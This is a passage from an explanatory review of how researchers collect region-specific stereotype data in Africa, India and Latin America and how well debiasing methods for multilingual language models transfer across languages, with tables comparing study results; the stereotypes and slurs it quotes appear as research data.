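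Outsiders are also unlikely to know the insults. The Indian answers included "Madrasi", a label for all South Indians that comes from the old name of one city, and *kaalu*, an insult for people with dark skin. Dev and colleagues compared the roughly 1,400 attributes in their data with an existing list of 1,800 attributes rated for offensiveness, and only 217 were on both. A filter using the existing list would therefore have no rating for about 85% of the Indian attributes.

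Even for gender, which matters everywhere, data from one country is hard to reuse in another. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. A language model extended lists of gender-related words, and three reviewers per country corrected them and added missing terms. Local annotators then labelled 9,600 comments. Classifiers trained partly on comments from the country they were tested on scored 0.83 out of 1 at recognising whether a comment referred to gender, and 0.67 at telling whether the reference was negative, neutral or positive. Classifiers trained only on comments from the other two countries scored 0.75 and 0.47.

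The language of a prompt can also change which groups a model stereotypes. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI testing company Giskard, analysed over 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages and found that harmful associations shifted towards groups that matter where the language is spoken. A developer who tested only the groups on an American list could miss these associations.

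### Telephone interviews in four African countries

Verma and colleagues worked with two organisations in the region, Mantaray and RAIN Africa, to recruit 410 adults: 101 in Ghana, 108 in Kenya, 100 in Nigeria and 101 in South Africa. They set quotas for the major ethnic groups so that no single group would dominate. The participants came from 56 ethnic groups and spoke more than 120 languages.

The researchers chose telephone interviews because many people have limited internet access and a written survey would miss much of what people express in speech. A moderator called each participant, spoke their preferred language and asked for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country. Interviews lasted at most 15 minutes, and participants gave about nine stereotypes on average. To keep the answers varied, nobody could give more than three about one group or five about one axis. Participants also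 rated how offensive each stereotype was, from 1 to 5, and could rate how common it was, from 1 to 4.

The moderators spoke the local languages but wrote down most of the answers in English, because many could not write the local language well enough and standard keyboards lack some of the characters. They took notes in the local language only for Swahili. Professional linguists later translated the English notes into the participants' languages and the Swahili notes into English.

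Most of the local-language entries are therefore translations of English notes, and may not contain the participant's own words. The moderators noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English. A linguist who sees only a mild English word can't tell how strong the original was, although the participant's offensiveness rating gives some indication. A project that needs the exact wording could record the calls, with permission, and have a fluent writer transcribe them.

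The dataset has 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 local languages. The local-language count is lower partly because the team did not translate interviews held in English and could not find linguists for some languages. That count also seems to include repeats. Kenya has 892 stereotypes in English but 1,358 in local languages, so some probably appear in both Swahili and another language. Some languages have few entries, such as Xhosa with 75 and Sotho with 72.

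Much of the content would be hard to guess from abroad. Witchcraft or related practices came up in 128 of the stereotypes, often in connection with the Ewe in Ghana or the Kisii and Kamba in Kenya. Another 152 were about wealth or showing it off, many of them about the Kikuyu in Kenya or the Igbo in Nigeria. The Swahili entries share only four identity terms with an earlier multilingual dataset that also covers Swahili, and add 168 new ones.

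### How often commercial models accepted these stereotypes

Verma and colleagues tested whether six commercial models would infer a trait from a person's group. One stereotype they recorded is that Mijikenda people, from the Kenyan coast, are lazy. A test question could be whether "The Mijikenda person bought a cake" implies "The lazy person bought a cake". It doesn't, so a model that answers yes has endorsed the stereotype. Human translators translated the test sentences into one widely used language per country.

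The table shows the percentage of items on which each model endorsed the stereotype, first in English and then in the local language.

| Model | Kenya: English / Swahili | Ghana: English / Akan | Nigeria: English / Hausa | South Africa: English / Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 23.6 / 19.8 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 17.0 | 5.7 / 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 7.8 | 8.1 / 9.3 | 2.5 / 3.2 |
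| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 / 20.6 | 12.9 / 27.2 | 11.0 / 16.0 | 7.2 / 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 34.4 | 18.7 / 30.7 | 16.0 / 18.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.0 / 17.0 | 9.3 / 19.5 | 7.8 / 16.8 | 4.5 / 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5 / 26.9 | 14.1 / 29.5 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 12.1 / 17.8 |

The models endorsed stereotypes more often in the local language than in English in 17 of the 24 comparisons, although the researchers stress in their summary that stereotyping was higher in English "in many cases". The local-language rate was higher in all six comparisons for Akan, all six for Hausa and four of the six for Zulu, but only one of the six for Swahili. Averaged over the models, the rate rose from 11.9% in English to 21.3% in Akan, and from 11.7% to 20.0% in Hausa.

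The researchers attribute the higher English rates to the models' poor command of the local languages, but poor command could also raise the rate in those languages. A model with a poor command of Akan may wrongly label one statement as following from another, whatever group is mentioned. Repeating the items with a group that doesn't carry the stereotype would help test this. If the model answered "yes" just as often, its answers would reflect poor command of the language rather than group bias.

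Newer models did not do better. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 in all eight columns of figures, and GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than GPT-4o in seven. Their developers had evidently not solved the problem by late 2025, at least for stereotypes of this kind.

### A smaller survey with a model's help

For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) collected stereotypes much more cheaply. They recruited 107 unpaid volunteers through social media and personal contacts and asked them to fill in an online survey in English or French. About 68% of the volunteers came from Nigeria, 20% from Kenya and 11% from Senegal. Most lived in cities and had good internet access, so the survey provides little evidence of what people in rural areas believe.

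The answers yielded 1,163 stereotypes about gender, age, profession, ethnicity, religion and other matters. Team members translated the French ones into English but did not systematically translate them back to check for changes in meaning. They then wrote an opposite for each stereotype, changing "Old people are intelligent" to "Old people are unintelligent", and "Igbo people are business-oriented" to "Igbo people are not business-oriented".

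After other models had refused to write negative statements about groups, the team gave DeepSeek-V3 some of the stereotypes as examples and asked for more. Reviewers judged about 95% of the first 500 pairs appropriate. With a second tool, the team brought the number of generated pairs to 3,917 and the total to 5,080, but it has not finished checking them.

The generated pairs are more specific than the volunteers' answers. One includes the claim that drivers of *matatus*, the minibuses common in Kenya, "drive like maniacs". The generated pairs also focus more on ethnicity and profession, which account for 69% of their stereotypes but 32% of the volunteers'. A plausible sentence from a model is not evidence that anyone in Kenya or Senegal holds the belief, so local reviewers need to check whether they have heard the stereotype as well as whether it makes sense.

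Le Beux and colleagues used only the volunteers' stereotypes to test eleven open models from 2019 to 2024, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. For each pair, they calculated

bias = log P(stereotype) − log P(opposite)

and counted how often the result was positive. As with StereoSet's stereotype score, an even split is neutral. Nine of the eleven models showed statistically significant bias, with shares between 0.63 and 0.78. The highest was for Llama 3.2 3B. The other two models, which specialise in finance and biomedicine, scored 0.50 and 0.55, close to what random choices would give.

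These results probably overstate group bias. "Unintelligent" is a rarer word than "intelligent", and adding "not" usually makes a sentence less probable, whichever group it describes. Comparing the result with that for a second group would remove much of this effect:

group effect = bias(group 1) − bias(group 2)

Suppose the bias for "business-oriented" is 4.0 for Igbo people and 3.5 for Yoruba people. Most of the preference then comes from the wording, and only 0.5 depends on the group. The published results fit this concern, since the models' preferences were strongest on age and profession and less consistent on ethnicity, the most local axis.

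### Student surveys in India

Dev and colleagues paid for a larger survey, which local coordinators distributed at urban and suburban public universities in four regions of India. These universities reserve places for disadvantaged castes and other groups, so the researchers expected more varied answers than from an online marketplace. Each student gave between 5 and 15 stereotypes in their own words. The 655 valid responses produced the SPICE dataset of more than 2,000 stereotypes.

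Asking an open question uncovered groups that researchers had not thought to list. SPICE has about 500 more identity terms than two earlier datasets, which had 27 between them. One of the earlier datasets started from researchers' word lists and the other from a language model's suggestions.

The dataset also records how many people in each region gave each stereotype. For example, 24 students in the west described Gujaratis as business people, but nobody in the other regions did. Only students in suburban southern India linked the Mangala caste with barbers. All four students who applied "Madrasi" to South Indians lived outside the south, in the west or north. A project that surveys only one region, or only members of the group concerned, would miss some of these stereotypes.

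The students were mostly aged 18 to 24, and they all had to answer in English, which many Indians can't write. The survey also left out North East India, although students elsewhere gave stereotypes about its people. Even so, when the researchers added the survey's extra stereotypes to the existing regional ones used for testing, the rate at which a model called XLNet made stereotyped inferences rose from 7.5% to 16.0%. Three other models showed smaller increases. All four models date from before 2021, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

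### Schools and workshops in Latin America

In *HESEIA*, Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) collected stereotypes through a course for teachers in and around Córdoba, Argentina. The course enrolled 370 teachers, and those who completed it taught lessons on bias to 5,370 students aged 13 to 19. Together they wrote 45,416 Spanish sentences. Because the teachers taught different subjects, the sentences include stereotypes that a general survey might miss, such as the belief that *cuarteto*, a popular local style of music, is for uneducated people.

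One exercise needed only pen and paper, so a small community could do it too. Each teacher wrote at least two sentences that differed in one attribute, such as "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and "A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor". They folded the sheet to hide their answers and passed it to a colleague, who responded to the same sentences. After at least four people had answered, the sheet went back to its author, who could see where others disagreed.

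Not all the published examples are strict counterfactual pairs. One pair asks how a person who is "poor and from Venezuela" has never been to jail, then changes the description to "rich and from Argentina". If a model treats the two versions differently, it is unclear whether wealth or nationality caused the difference. The teachers also kept openly offensive sentences out of the lessons, which was sensible with children present but means the examples omit the worst stereotypes.

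Four language models had more trouble with these sentences than with older datasets. For example, when asked whether each sentence expressed a stereotype, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered "don't know" for 52.75% of them, compared with 32.87% for a Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs. Some of the stereotypes may be unfamiliar to the models, but others may be unclear without the context of the lesson in which a student wrote them.

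*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025) describes a related project that tried to avoid collecting the same well-known stereotypes repeatedly. Its 83 participants came from 15 countries. A program showed each participant a nationality and an attribute, and the participant rated from 1 to 5 how well known the association was in their region. They could then suggest another attribute for that nationality or another nationality for that attribute, and each suggestion went into the pool for others to rate. The program prioritized items about the participant's own region and items with fewer than three ratings.

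This took about 300 hours in total, compared with about 8,535 for HESEIA, and produced 4,789 associations. The share of concepts that other datasets lacked was slightly higher, at 29.7% against 27.8%. But the smaller project covers only nationality, so it can't replace a survey of ethnic groups or regions within a country.

Participants rated positive associations with their own nationality as better known than negative ones, with averages of 4.27 and 3.51. For other nationalities, the averages were almost the same, at 3.53 and 3.43. The researchers suggest that people play down negative stereotypes about their own group. This may be true, but participants still rated these stereotypes as slightly better known than negative ones about others. It is safer to ask both members and outsiders than to rely on either for the full picture.

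Many of the associations are not harmful stereotypes. The largest category is food and cooking, with 792 entries, including one that links Chile with *piscola*, a popular drink there. Only 338 entries, or 7%, are negative traits. This affects the project's test of debiasing, in which models had to name the country an attribute belonged to or answer "unknown". Asking the models to remove bias from their first answer reduced the bias score by 54% on average, compared with 76% across the benchmarks tested. The researchers conclude that standard methods work poorly on regional stereotypes, but some associations, such as piscola with Chile, are facts that there is no reason to remove. The same instruction reduced the score by 68% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Gemini 3 Flash, two of the newest models.

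### From a list of stereotypes to training pairs

The African, Indian and Latin American projects above built tests but did not train language models on counterfactual pairs. Verma and colleagues suggested using their data to generate such pairs but did not try it. Koch and colleagues did train models on local data, but only to classify comments. It is therefore still unknown how much a local list improves debiasing.

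The lists also need work before anyone can train on them. The AfriStereo pairs reverse the attribute instead of changing the group. A counterfactual partner for "Old people are intelligent" would be "Young people are intelligent". Even then, thousands of blunt generalisations would make poor training text. The following steps would produce more useful pairs:

1. Count how many people gave each stereotype, and where they came from. If only one person gave it, ask others whether they know it.
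2. Choose groups that people really do compare, such as the Kikuyu and the Luo in Kenya. Write a term list with the neutral name of each group, its plural and its common spellings. Keep insults on a separate list that helps to find biased text, and don't use them as replacements.
3. Collect ordinary sentences in which the stereotype could influence a prediction. Instead of "Mijikenda people are lazy", use a sentence about a Mijikenda clerk who left work early, along with others about a Mijikenda clerk who stayed late.
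4. Change the group and everything that reveals it. A Kikuyu man called Kamau who grew up in Nyeri might become a Luo man called Otieno who grew up in Kisumu, with the same job and the same behaviour.
5. Ask members of both groups to read the pair. They can spot a name that belongs to the wrong community or a sentence that is true of only one group.
6. Keep some stereotypes and sentence patterns out of the training data, so that the test doesn't merely repeat what the model has seen.

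For the third step, it helps to check how often a group and an attribute occur together. Dev and colleagues did this for English Wikipedia and found "Christian" and "poor" in the same sentence 979 times but "Kashmiri" and "militant" only 7 times. Someone has to read the examples, because a sentence with both words may contradict the stereotype or be about something else. If only a handful exist, local writers will need to supply the rest.

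If a project chooses six groups, collects 100 sentences about each and rewrites every sentence for two of the other groups, it has

6 × 100 × 2 = 1,200 pairs

At three minutes per rewrite, this takes about 60 hours. Choosing the groups and the sentences requires most of the skill, so the survey matters more than the number of pairs.

### Consent, pay and ownership

Researchers who run a stereotype survey ask people to repeat unpleasant beliefs about their neighbours, and sometimes about themselves. The projects treated and protected their participants in different ways.

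| Project | What participants received | How the researchers protected identities |
|---|---|---|
| SAFARI | A payment above the local minimum wage | Removed personal details and used untraceable codes |
| AfriStereo | No payment | Published only combined data |
| SPICE | 1,000 rupees each | Published totals for each stereotype |
| HESEIA | A free accredited course and meals for teachers | Kept only optional age and gender |
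| LACES | Travel costs, or computing credits and training | Linked answers only to nationality |

Payment affects who takes part. Unpaid volunteers tend to have free time and an interest in the subject, which may partly explain why Le Beux and colleagues heard mainly from well-connected city dwellers. A fair wage makes it easier for others to join. A free course offered in place of a wage suits teachers but would be of little use to a farmer.

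Researchers need to make sure that participants understand what they are agreeing to. Verma and colleagues had moderators explain the study aloud as well as in writing, and participants could skip questions or withdraw. For HESEIA, teachers helped to rewrite the consent form so that teenagers could understand it. People who label abusive text may also need support. For *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with civil-society groups to collect and label online abuse of women in Swahili, African French and Levantine Arabic. Before the annotators started, a specialist trained them to recognise signs of trauma and limit their exposure.

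In a small community, removing names may not be enough to keep participants anonymous. Only one of the Kenyan participants in SAFARI described themselves as Taita, and the recruiters also asked about age, home town, religion and occupation. Publishing these details next to the answers would make that person easy to find.

Totals can also identify people. Dev and colleagues published how many people of each region, gender, religion and caste gave a stereotype, so if only one person gave it, the totals describe that person. About 4% of the students, roughly 26 people, belonged to the Scheduled Tribes, an official category for historically disadvantaged indigenous communities. That is about three at each of the eight sites, and a classmate might recognise one of them. A simple precaution is to leave out the breakdown when fewer than, say, five people gave the same answer.

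Text from the internet carries a similar risk. Koch and colleagues removed usernames and links from the comments they quote, but acknowledge that readers may still be able to find the comments by searching for their wording. Rewriting a comment before publication makes this harder, and a project producing counterfactual pairs has to rewrite its sentences anyway.

It is harder to settle who owns the data. Google researchers took part in SAFARI, SPICE and LACES, and Google helped fund HESEIA. Some of this work might not exist without the company's money and staff. But the SAFARI data is in Google's public repository, and the people interviewed can't easily take back an answer once others have downloaded it. The LACES licence lets anyone, including companies, use the data if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms.

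HESEIA gave local people more control. A university in Córdoba hosted the computing, and schools that used the project's software could view and delete what their students had written. A community that works with an outside laboratory could ask for something similar. Before the first interview, the two sides should agree on who keeps any recordings, who may correct the list, and whether the laboratory may train commercial models on it.

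## Borrowing pairs through translation and transfer

A society that can't produce its own pairs can borrow from English in several ways. The first four rows of the table are roughly in order of cost. The last method is also cheap, but its users must be able to change the model's internal calculations.

| Substitute | What it takes locally | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train on English pairs only | Nothing | The effect may not reach the other language |
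| Translate the term list | Ordinary text and a speaker to correct the list | Ungrammatical swaps |
| Translate the finished pairs | A good translation system and people to check its output | Unnatural text, or pairs that no longer differ |
| Pool related languages | Translated pairs in several languages | Gains in one language and losses in another |
| Remove a bias direction computed from English | Nothing | Loss of information that the model needs |

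### Training on English pairs only

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages and often represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. Training it on English pairs may therefore also reduce its bias in Thai. This would be an example of cross-lingual transfer, in which training a model in one language changes its behavior in another.

Zhou and Lu tested this with XLM-R, using a tenth of English Wikipedia. They measured bias as the average gap between the model's scores for the two sentences in each CrowS-Pairs item, which they had translated into each language. The table shows how much each method reduced the gap. SentenceDebias is a projection method, explained below.

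| Language tested | CDA | Dropout, no swaps | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |

CDA had less than a third of the effect in Thai that it had in English. Dropout did slightly better than CDA in Thai and about as well in Indonesian, so CDA's swaps may have contributed nothing in these two languages.

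Larger models respond more strongly to debiasing. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) trained four chat models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters on about 95,000 English texts from PANDA. Bias in other languages fell on all three of their benchmarks in nearly every case, but the models also became much worse at answering general-knowledge questions and produced less varied text.

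After this training, the models also replied in the wrong language more often. Even before it, the four models continued only 72% to 83% of non-English prompts entirely in the same language. A lower bias score is of little use to someone who writes in Maltese and gets an answer in English. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing in the language that people will use, especially if the model has seen little text in that language.

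### Translating the term list

A project can use a translated term list to swap words in text originally written in the local language. This avoids translated sentences, but the list needs work beyond translation.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (Galea and Borg, 2025) used machine translation to turn an English gender list into Maltese, and a native-speaking linguist corrected the result. Some pairs were dropped because two English words had the same translation, such as "gal" and "chick", which both became *tfajla*. Others were dropped because a word, such as "brideprice", had no Maltese equivalent. The final list had 193 pairs.

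A program then applied the list to 411,000 Maltese sentences, without reinflection, and changed 17.4% of them, or about 71,500. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% had grammatical errors, so around 18,000 of all the swapped sentences were probably faulty. Galea and Borg considered this too many to correct by hand.

Even so, CDA was the most effective of the four methods they tried. It moved the CrowS-Pairs score of BERTu, a model trained only on Maltese, from 55.4 to 49.2, where 50 is ideal. Dropout training on the same text without swaps only lowered the score to 53.9, so the swaps seem to have helped. The multilingual model mBERTu went from 51.2 to 48.8, which is no closer to 50. The researchers did not test whether CDA had harmed the models' Maltese, as plain swapping harmed grammar in Zmigrod and colleagues' Spanish experiment.

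A translated list can also lack words that matter locally. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues translated English lists into French, German and Dutch for *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), then asked native speakers for pairs that English doesn't have. The pairs they added probably include *boulanger/boulangère*, since English uses "baker" for both men and women.

The researchers tried to exclude words with several meanings, but some remained. The Dutch list contains *zijn*, which means "his" but also "are", so a program that ignores context would turn "we are" into "we her". In the French list, *femme* is the counterpart of both *homme* (man) and *mari* (husband), because it means both "woman" and "wife". Finding such problems requires applying the list to a few hundred real sentences and reading the results, because correcting it word by word won't reveal them.

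The same word list and text can produce very different results in different models. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used DeepL to translate English word lists into German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and checked the German and Chinese versions by hand. They swapped words in Wikipedia text from each language and measured how far each model's CrowS-Pairs score was from 50. After CDA in a single language, the distance for the Spanish gender score rose from 4.26 points to 22.81 in mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, but fell from 8.60 to 0.26 in XLM-R.

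XLM-R was trained with the same unchecked Spanish list and faulty agreement, so these alone don't explain mBERT's result. Liang and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed (the number that determines, among other things, the order of the examples), so chance may have played a part. They also reported only the distance from 50, so we can't tell whether mBERT became more stereotyped or overcorrected. A project that uses a translated list should train at least three times with different seeds before trusting the result.

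### Translating the finished pairs

Another approach is to swap the words in English first and then translate both sentences. The translation system supplies the word endings, so the project needs no treebank or inflection model.

Vashishtha and colleagues did this for Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. They used their own list of keywords about Indian food, places, languages and religions to select 20,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. They then added Indian first names to a list of 193 English gender pairs, swapped the words and names in the sentences, and machine-translated the results.

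To test the models, they translated the 14 DisCo templates into the six languages and had native speakers correct the translations. They filled the templates with local names, from 19 pairs in Tamil to 164 in Hindi. The table gives the average score for the six languages, and lower scores mean less bias.

| Pairs used for training | XLM-R | mBERT | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
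| English | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The tested language | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| English and the tested language | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| All six and English | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

English pairs alone helped only XLM-R, and not by much. Adding translated pairs in the tested language improved all three models, even though nobody had corrected the translations.

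But the amount of training differed greatly. The English run lasted 50,000 steps of 32 sentences, or 1.6 million sentences counting repeats. The other runs made a single pass through their data, which for one language would be about 40,000 sentences if the set included both the originals and the swapped versions. Pairs in the tested language therefore did as well as English pairs or slightly better with perhaps a fortieth of the training, which makes them look more valuable than the table suggests. But the study included no model trained on the same translations without swaps, so some of the improvement could come from extra exposure to Indian languages.

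Translation can also remove the contrast that makes a pair useful. Bengali doesn't have separate words for "he" and "she", so the two sentences of a pair can become identical. This may be one reason Bengali improved so little, from 0.94 to 0.87 at best with XLM-R. In languages that mark gender, a translation system may choose a masculine form in both sentences, or word them differently in ways unrelated to gender. A program can detect identical translations, but someone who speaks the language has to check for these other errors.

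Galea and Borg directly compared borrowed and local data in their Maltese experiments. They used GuiDebias, a method that trains on a small set of purpose-written sentences. One version of the set was machine-translated from the English original, with some words left in English. For the other, ChatGPT wrote short Maltese sentences from the corrected word list, and the researchers checked them.

The translated set moved BERTu's CrowS-Pairs score further from 50, from 55.4 to 57.8, while the local set left it almost unchanged at 55.5. For mBERTu, the translated set gave a better CrowS-Pairs score than the local set, 51.6 against 53.3. But the local set did better on a word-association test, reducing the average effect from 0.54 to 0.28, while the translated set reduced it to 0.43. The local set did slightly better overall, but neither worked well.

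Some evidence also comes from two smaller African languages, Amharic and Afaan Oromo, which are official languages of Ethiopia. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias for Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Binegde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined data filtering, CDA and self-debiasing, and reduced bias by 7% to 12% on a version of StereoSet that native speakers had checked. The combined result doesn't show how much CDA contributed. Self-debiasing may have contributed little, since in the Indian languages it slightly increased XLM-R's bias and raised IndicBERT's average from 0.83 to about 0.90.

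### Pooling related languages

If several neighbouring languages each have a small set of pairs, a project can train one model on all of them. In Vashishtha and colleagues' experiment, this gave XLM-R its best average score, 0.77 (lower is better). That was only slightly better than training on English plus the tested language, and the advantage came entirely from Punjabi, where pooling lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.61. Without Punjabi, the average would be 0.81 with pooling and 0.78 with English plus the tested language. Gujarati and Marathi speakers would have been better off without pooling.

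The results are more convincing for IndicBERT, a small model built for Indian languages. Pooling beat English plus the tested language in all six languages. The pool contained six times as many sentences as a set for one language, so the improvement may come partly from the amount of data. But enlarging the pool with English made the results worse for all three models, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

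Languages don't have to belong to the same family to count as related. Tamil belongs to a different family from the other five, but its score still fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Vashishtha and colleagues think both shared culture and similar grammar help.

Pooling distant languages has worked less well. Liang and colleagues combined swapped text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The table shows the average distance from 50 in the four languages other than English.

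| Model and training | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, untreated | 4.71 | 7.02 | 16.08 |
| mBERT, one language | 9.97 | 9.04 | 19.26 |
| mBERT, pooled | 4.85 | 7.16 | 15.05 |
| XLM-R, untreated | 6.96 | 7.84 | 15.64 |
| XLM-R, one language | 3.20 | 10.76 | 10.42 |
| XLM-R, pooled | 4.73 | 12.31 | 11.50 |

Pooling avoided the damage that training in one language did to mBERT, but left the model about as biased as before. For XLM-R, training in one language worked better than pooling on all three axes. The researchers conclude that multilingual methods are better, but pooled CDA alone doesn't support that conclusion, which rests mainly on combining pooled CDA with translated self-debiasing instructions.

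Experiments on a different task are more favourable. Wang and colleagues used counterfactual texts to make topic and inference classifiers more robust, not to reduce group bias. Training on English counterfactuals alone generally made the classifiers less robust. The classifiers did better when the researchers translated the counterfactuals and trained on several languages at once, most clearly in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. This supports including the local language in the training set, though it may not carry over to stereotypes.

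### Removing a bias direction computed from English

Projection methods leave the model's parameters alone and edit the lists of numbers it calculates for each text. SentenceDebias works as follows:

1. Collect sentences that contain words from a term list, and make swapped versions.
2. Have the model turn each sentence into a vector h, and subtract the average of each group of matching versions. What remains is mostly the difference between the social groups.
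3. Find the direction v in which these differences are largest.
4. Whenever the model runs, remove that direction from its final vectors.

If v has length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

where h · v measures how far h extends in the direction v. After the edit, two sentences that differed only in this direction have the same vector.

Removing the English direction works in another language only if the difference between groups points in nearly the same direction there. If the two directions are at an angle θ, removing the English one leaves a fraction sin θ of the local difference, which is 17% at 10 degrees, 50% at 30 degrees and 87% at 60 degrees.

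Zhou and Lu's results suggest that the directions can be fairly close. SentenceDebias reduced bias by 34% in Thai and 38% in Chinese, more than in English. Zhou and Lu suggest that languages share a common set of bias directions inside the model. But XLM-R was much more biased in Thai to begin with. A 34% reduction lowers its Thai score from 63.4 to about 41.6, which is still above its English score of 37.1 before debiasing.

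The method also removes information that the model may need. In a language where adjectives agree with the gender of the person they describe, the final vectors must carry gender for the model to choose the right ending. So a smaller gap between two sentences could mean less stereotyping or worse grammar. Testing the model's grammar after projection would help distinguish the two.

Reusens and colleagues compared five debiasing methods on mBERT in English, French, German and Dutch, trying every combination of debiasing language and test language. SentenceDebias reduced bias by 13% on average, and dropout reduced it by 10%. CDA had almost no average effect. CDA with English pairs raised the model's religion bias score in English from 60.0 to 75.3, so the method failed even without transfer to another language.

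Projection transferred poorly between languages on a newer model. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied SentenceDebias to Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. Removing a direction computed from English hardly changed the scores in French, German and Dutch. When they plotted the model's vectors, sentences clustered by language instead of meaning, which could explain the poor transfer.

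Their remedy was to translate the vectors into a shared space first. They trained an encoder E, which compresses a vector from any of the four languages into 128 numbers, and a separate decoder D for each language, which turns these numbers back into a vector. If x and y are the vectors of the same sentence in two languages, the loss has four parts:

L = L(x→x) + L(y→y) + L(x→y) + L(y→x)

The first two parts are small when each vector can be recovered from its own compressed version. The last two are small when the compressed version of one language's sentence can also produce the other language's vector. This pushes sentences with the same meaning towards the same compressed version. Debiasing then means encoding h, removing the bias direction from E(h), and decoding the result.

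The table shows the average distance from the ideal CrowS-Pairs score of 50, with English as the debiasing language.

| Language tested | Untreated | SentenceDebias, original vectors | SentenceDebias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

These are large improvements, but the test used samples of only 40 sentence pairs. With samples that small, a model choosing at random would score about 6.3 points away from 50 on average. The German and Dutch scores in the shared space are about that far from 50. The bias may be gone, or compressing everything into 128 numbers may have made the model less able to tell the sentences apart. In preliminary tests on three English language tasks, performance changed by at most 1.3%, which suggests the model still works well in English but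 doesn't show whether it does in Dutch.

Peng and colleagues also needed 152,938 sentences from TED talk transcripts, each available in all four languages. A small language is unlikely to have a translation corpus of that size, and machine-translated sentences might not align as well.

Work on sentiment suggests a method that takes less effort. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from lists of positive and negative words and added it to a model's vectors to change the tone of its output. In languages with less text, word lists pooled from 11 languages mostly worked better than an English list. With Gemma 3, the share of outputs with the right tone in the right language rose from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa. Strong English directions sometimes made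 the output incoherent, probably because they were too large for the model's weaker representations of other languages.

A project could compute a gender direction from pooled lists in the same way, but nobody has shown that this reduces stereotypes. The sentiment lists were translated from an English one, so, as Laurent and colleagues acknowledge, a direction computed from them may impose English ideas of what counts as positive on other languages.

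### Why the studies disagree about transfer

Zhou and Lu conclude that debiasing transfers effectively. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that transfer from English is limited, while Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that transfer works but does too much harm. Much of the disagreement over CDA disappears when the results are grouped by model.

| Model | Languages tested | Change in bias after CDA with English pairs |
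|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | Six Indian languages | 4% lower |
| XLM-R | Chinese, Russian, Thai, Indonesian | 4% to 6% lower |
| mBERT | Six Indian languages | 2% higher |
| mBERT | French, German, Dutch | 13% higher, 15% higher, 5% lower |
| IndicBERT | Six Indian languages | No change |

The studies used different measures, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but their results are consistent. In both studies that tried English pairs, the pairs helped XLM-R slightly but didn't reliably help mBERT. The terms "effective" and "limited" both describe this small effect.

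The method matters at least as much. Projection did far better than CDA on XLM-R and mBERT, but not on Aya Expanse unless the researchers aligned the languages first. Results on XLM-R, a 2019 model, are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for a current model.

The target language has a less predictable effect on transfer. In XLM-R, debiasing with English pairs did not reduce bias in Hindi, the Indian language with the most text, and reduced it most in Punjabi, which has much less. Neplenbroek and colleagues found weaker transfer to Dutch, Catalan and Maltese, which they attribute to the smaller amount of training text in those languages. Across languages, however, the amount of web text was a much better predictor of transfer for training against toxic language than for debiasing.

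Two studies involving Dutch both favour training in the local language. Reusens and colleagues found that methods with extra training worked best when the training text was Dutch, the language with the least text of their four. Neplenbroek and colleagues' results appear to contradict this only because they trained in English and tested in Dutch. Dutch has far more text than most languages discussed here, so neither result is strong evidence about a language like Fijian.

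Transfer may look better than it is because of where the test sentences come from. All the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet results above concern stereotypes that Americans wrote down and that people or machines later translated. A method that weakens an American stereotype in English has a good chance of weakening the same stereotype in translation. This is transfer between languages, but it does not show whether the method weakens stereotypes that exist only in the other society.

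Translation can also change what an item tests. One English pair describes Greg or Cynthia as a successful marijuana entrepreneur. The German version leaves out the marijuana and calls Gregor or Magdalena a successful entrepreneur, so it tests a different stereotype. The Maltese CrowS-Pairs handles this better because native speakers adapted the sentences to local culture. Vashishtha and colleagues avoid American stereotypes by using more neutral templates, which cover only what a person with a local name likes or does. With these templates, they reached one of the more cautious conclusions about transfer.

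### When to borrow, and what to check

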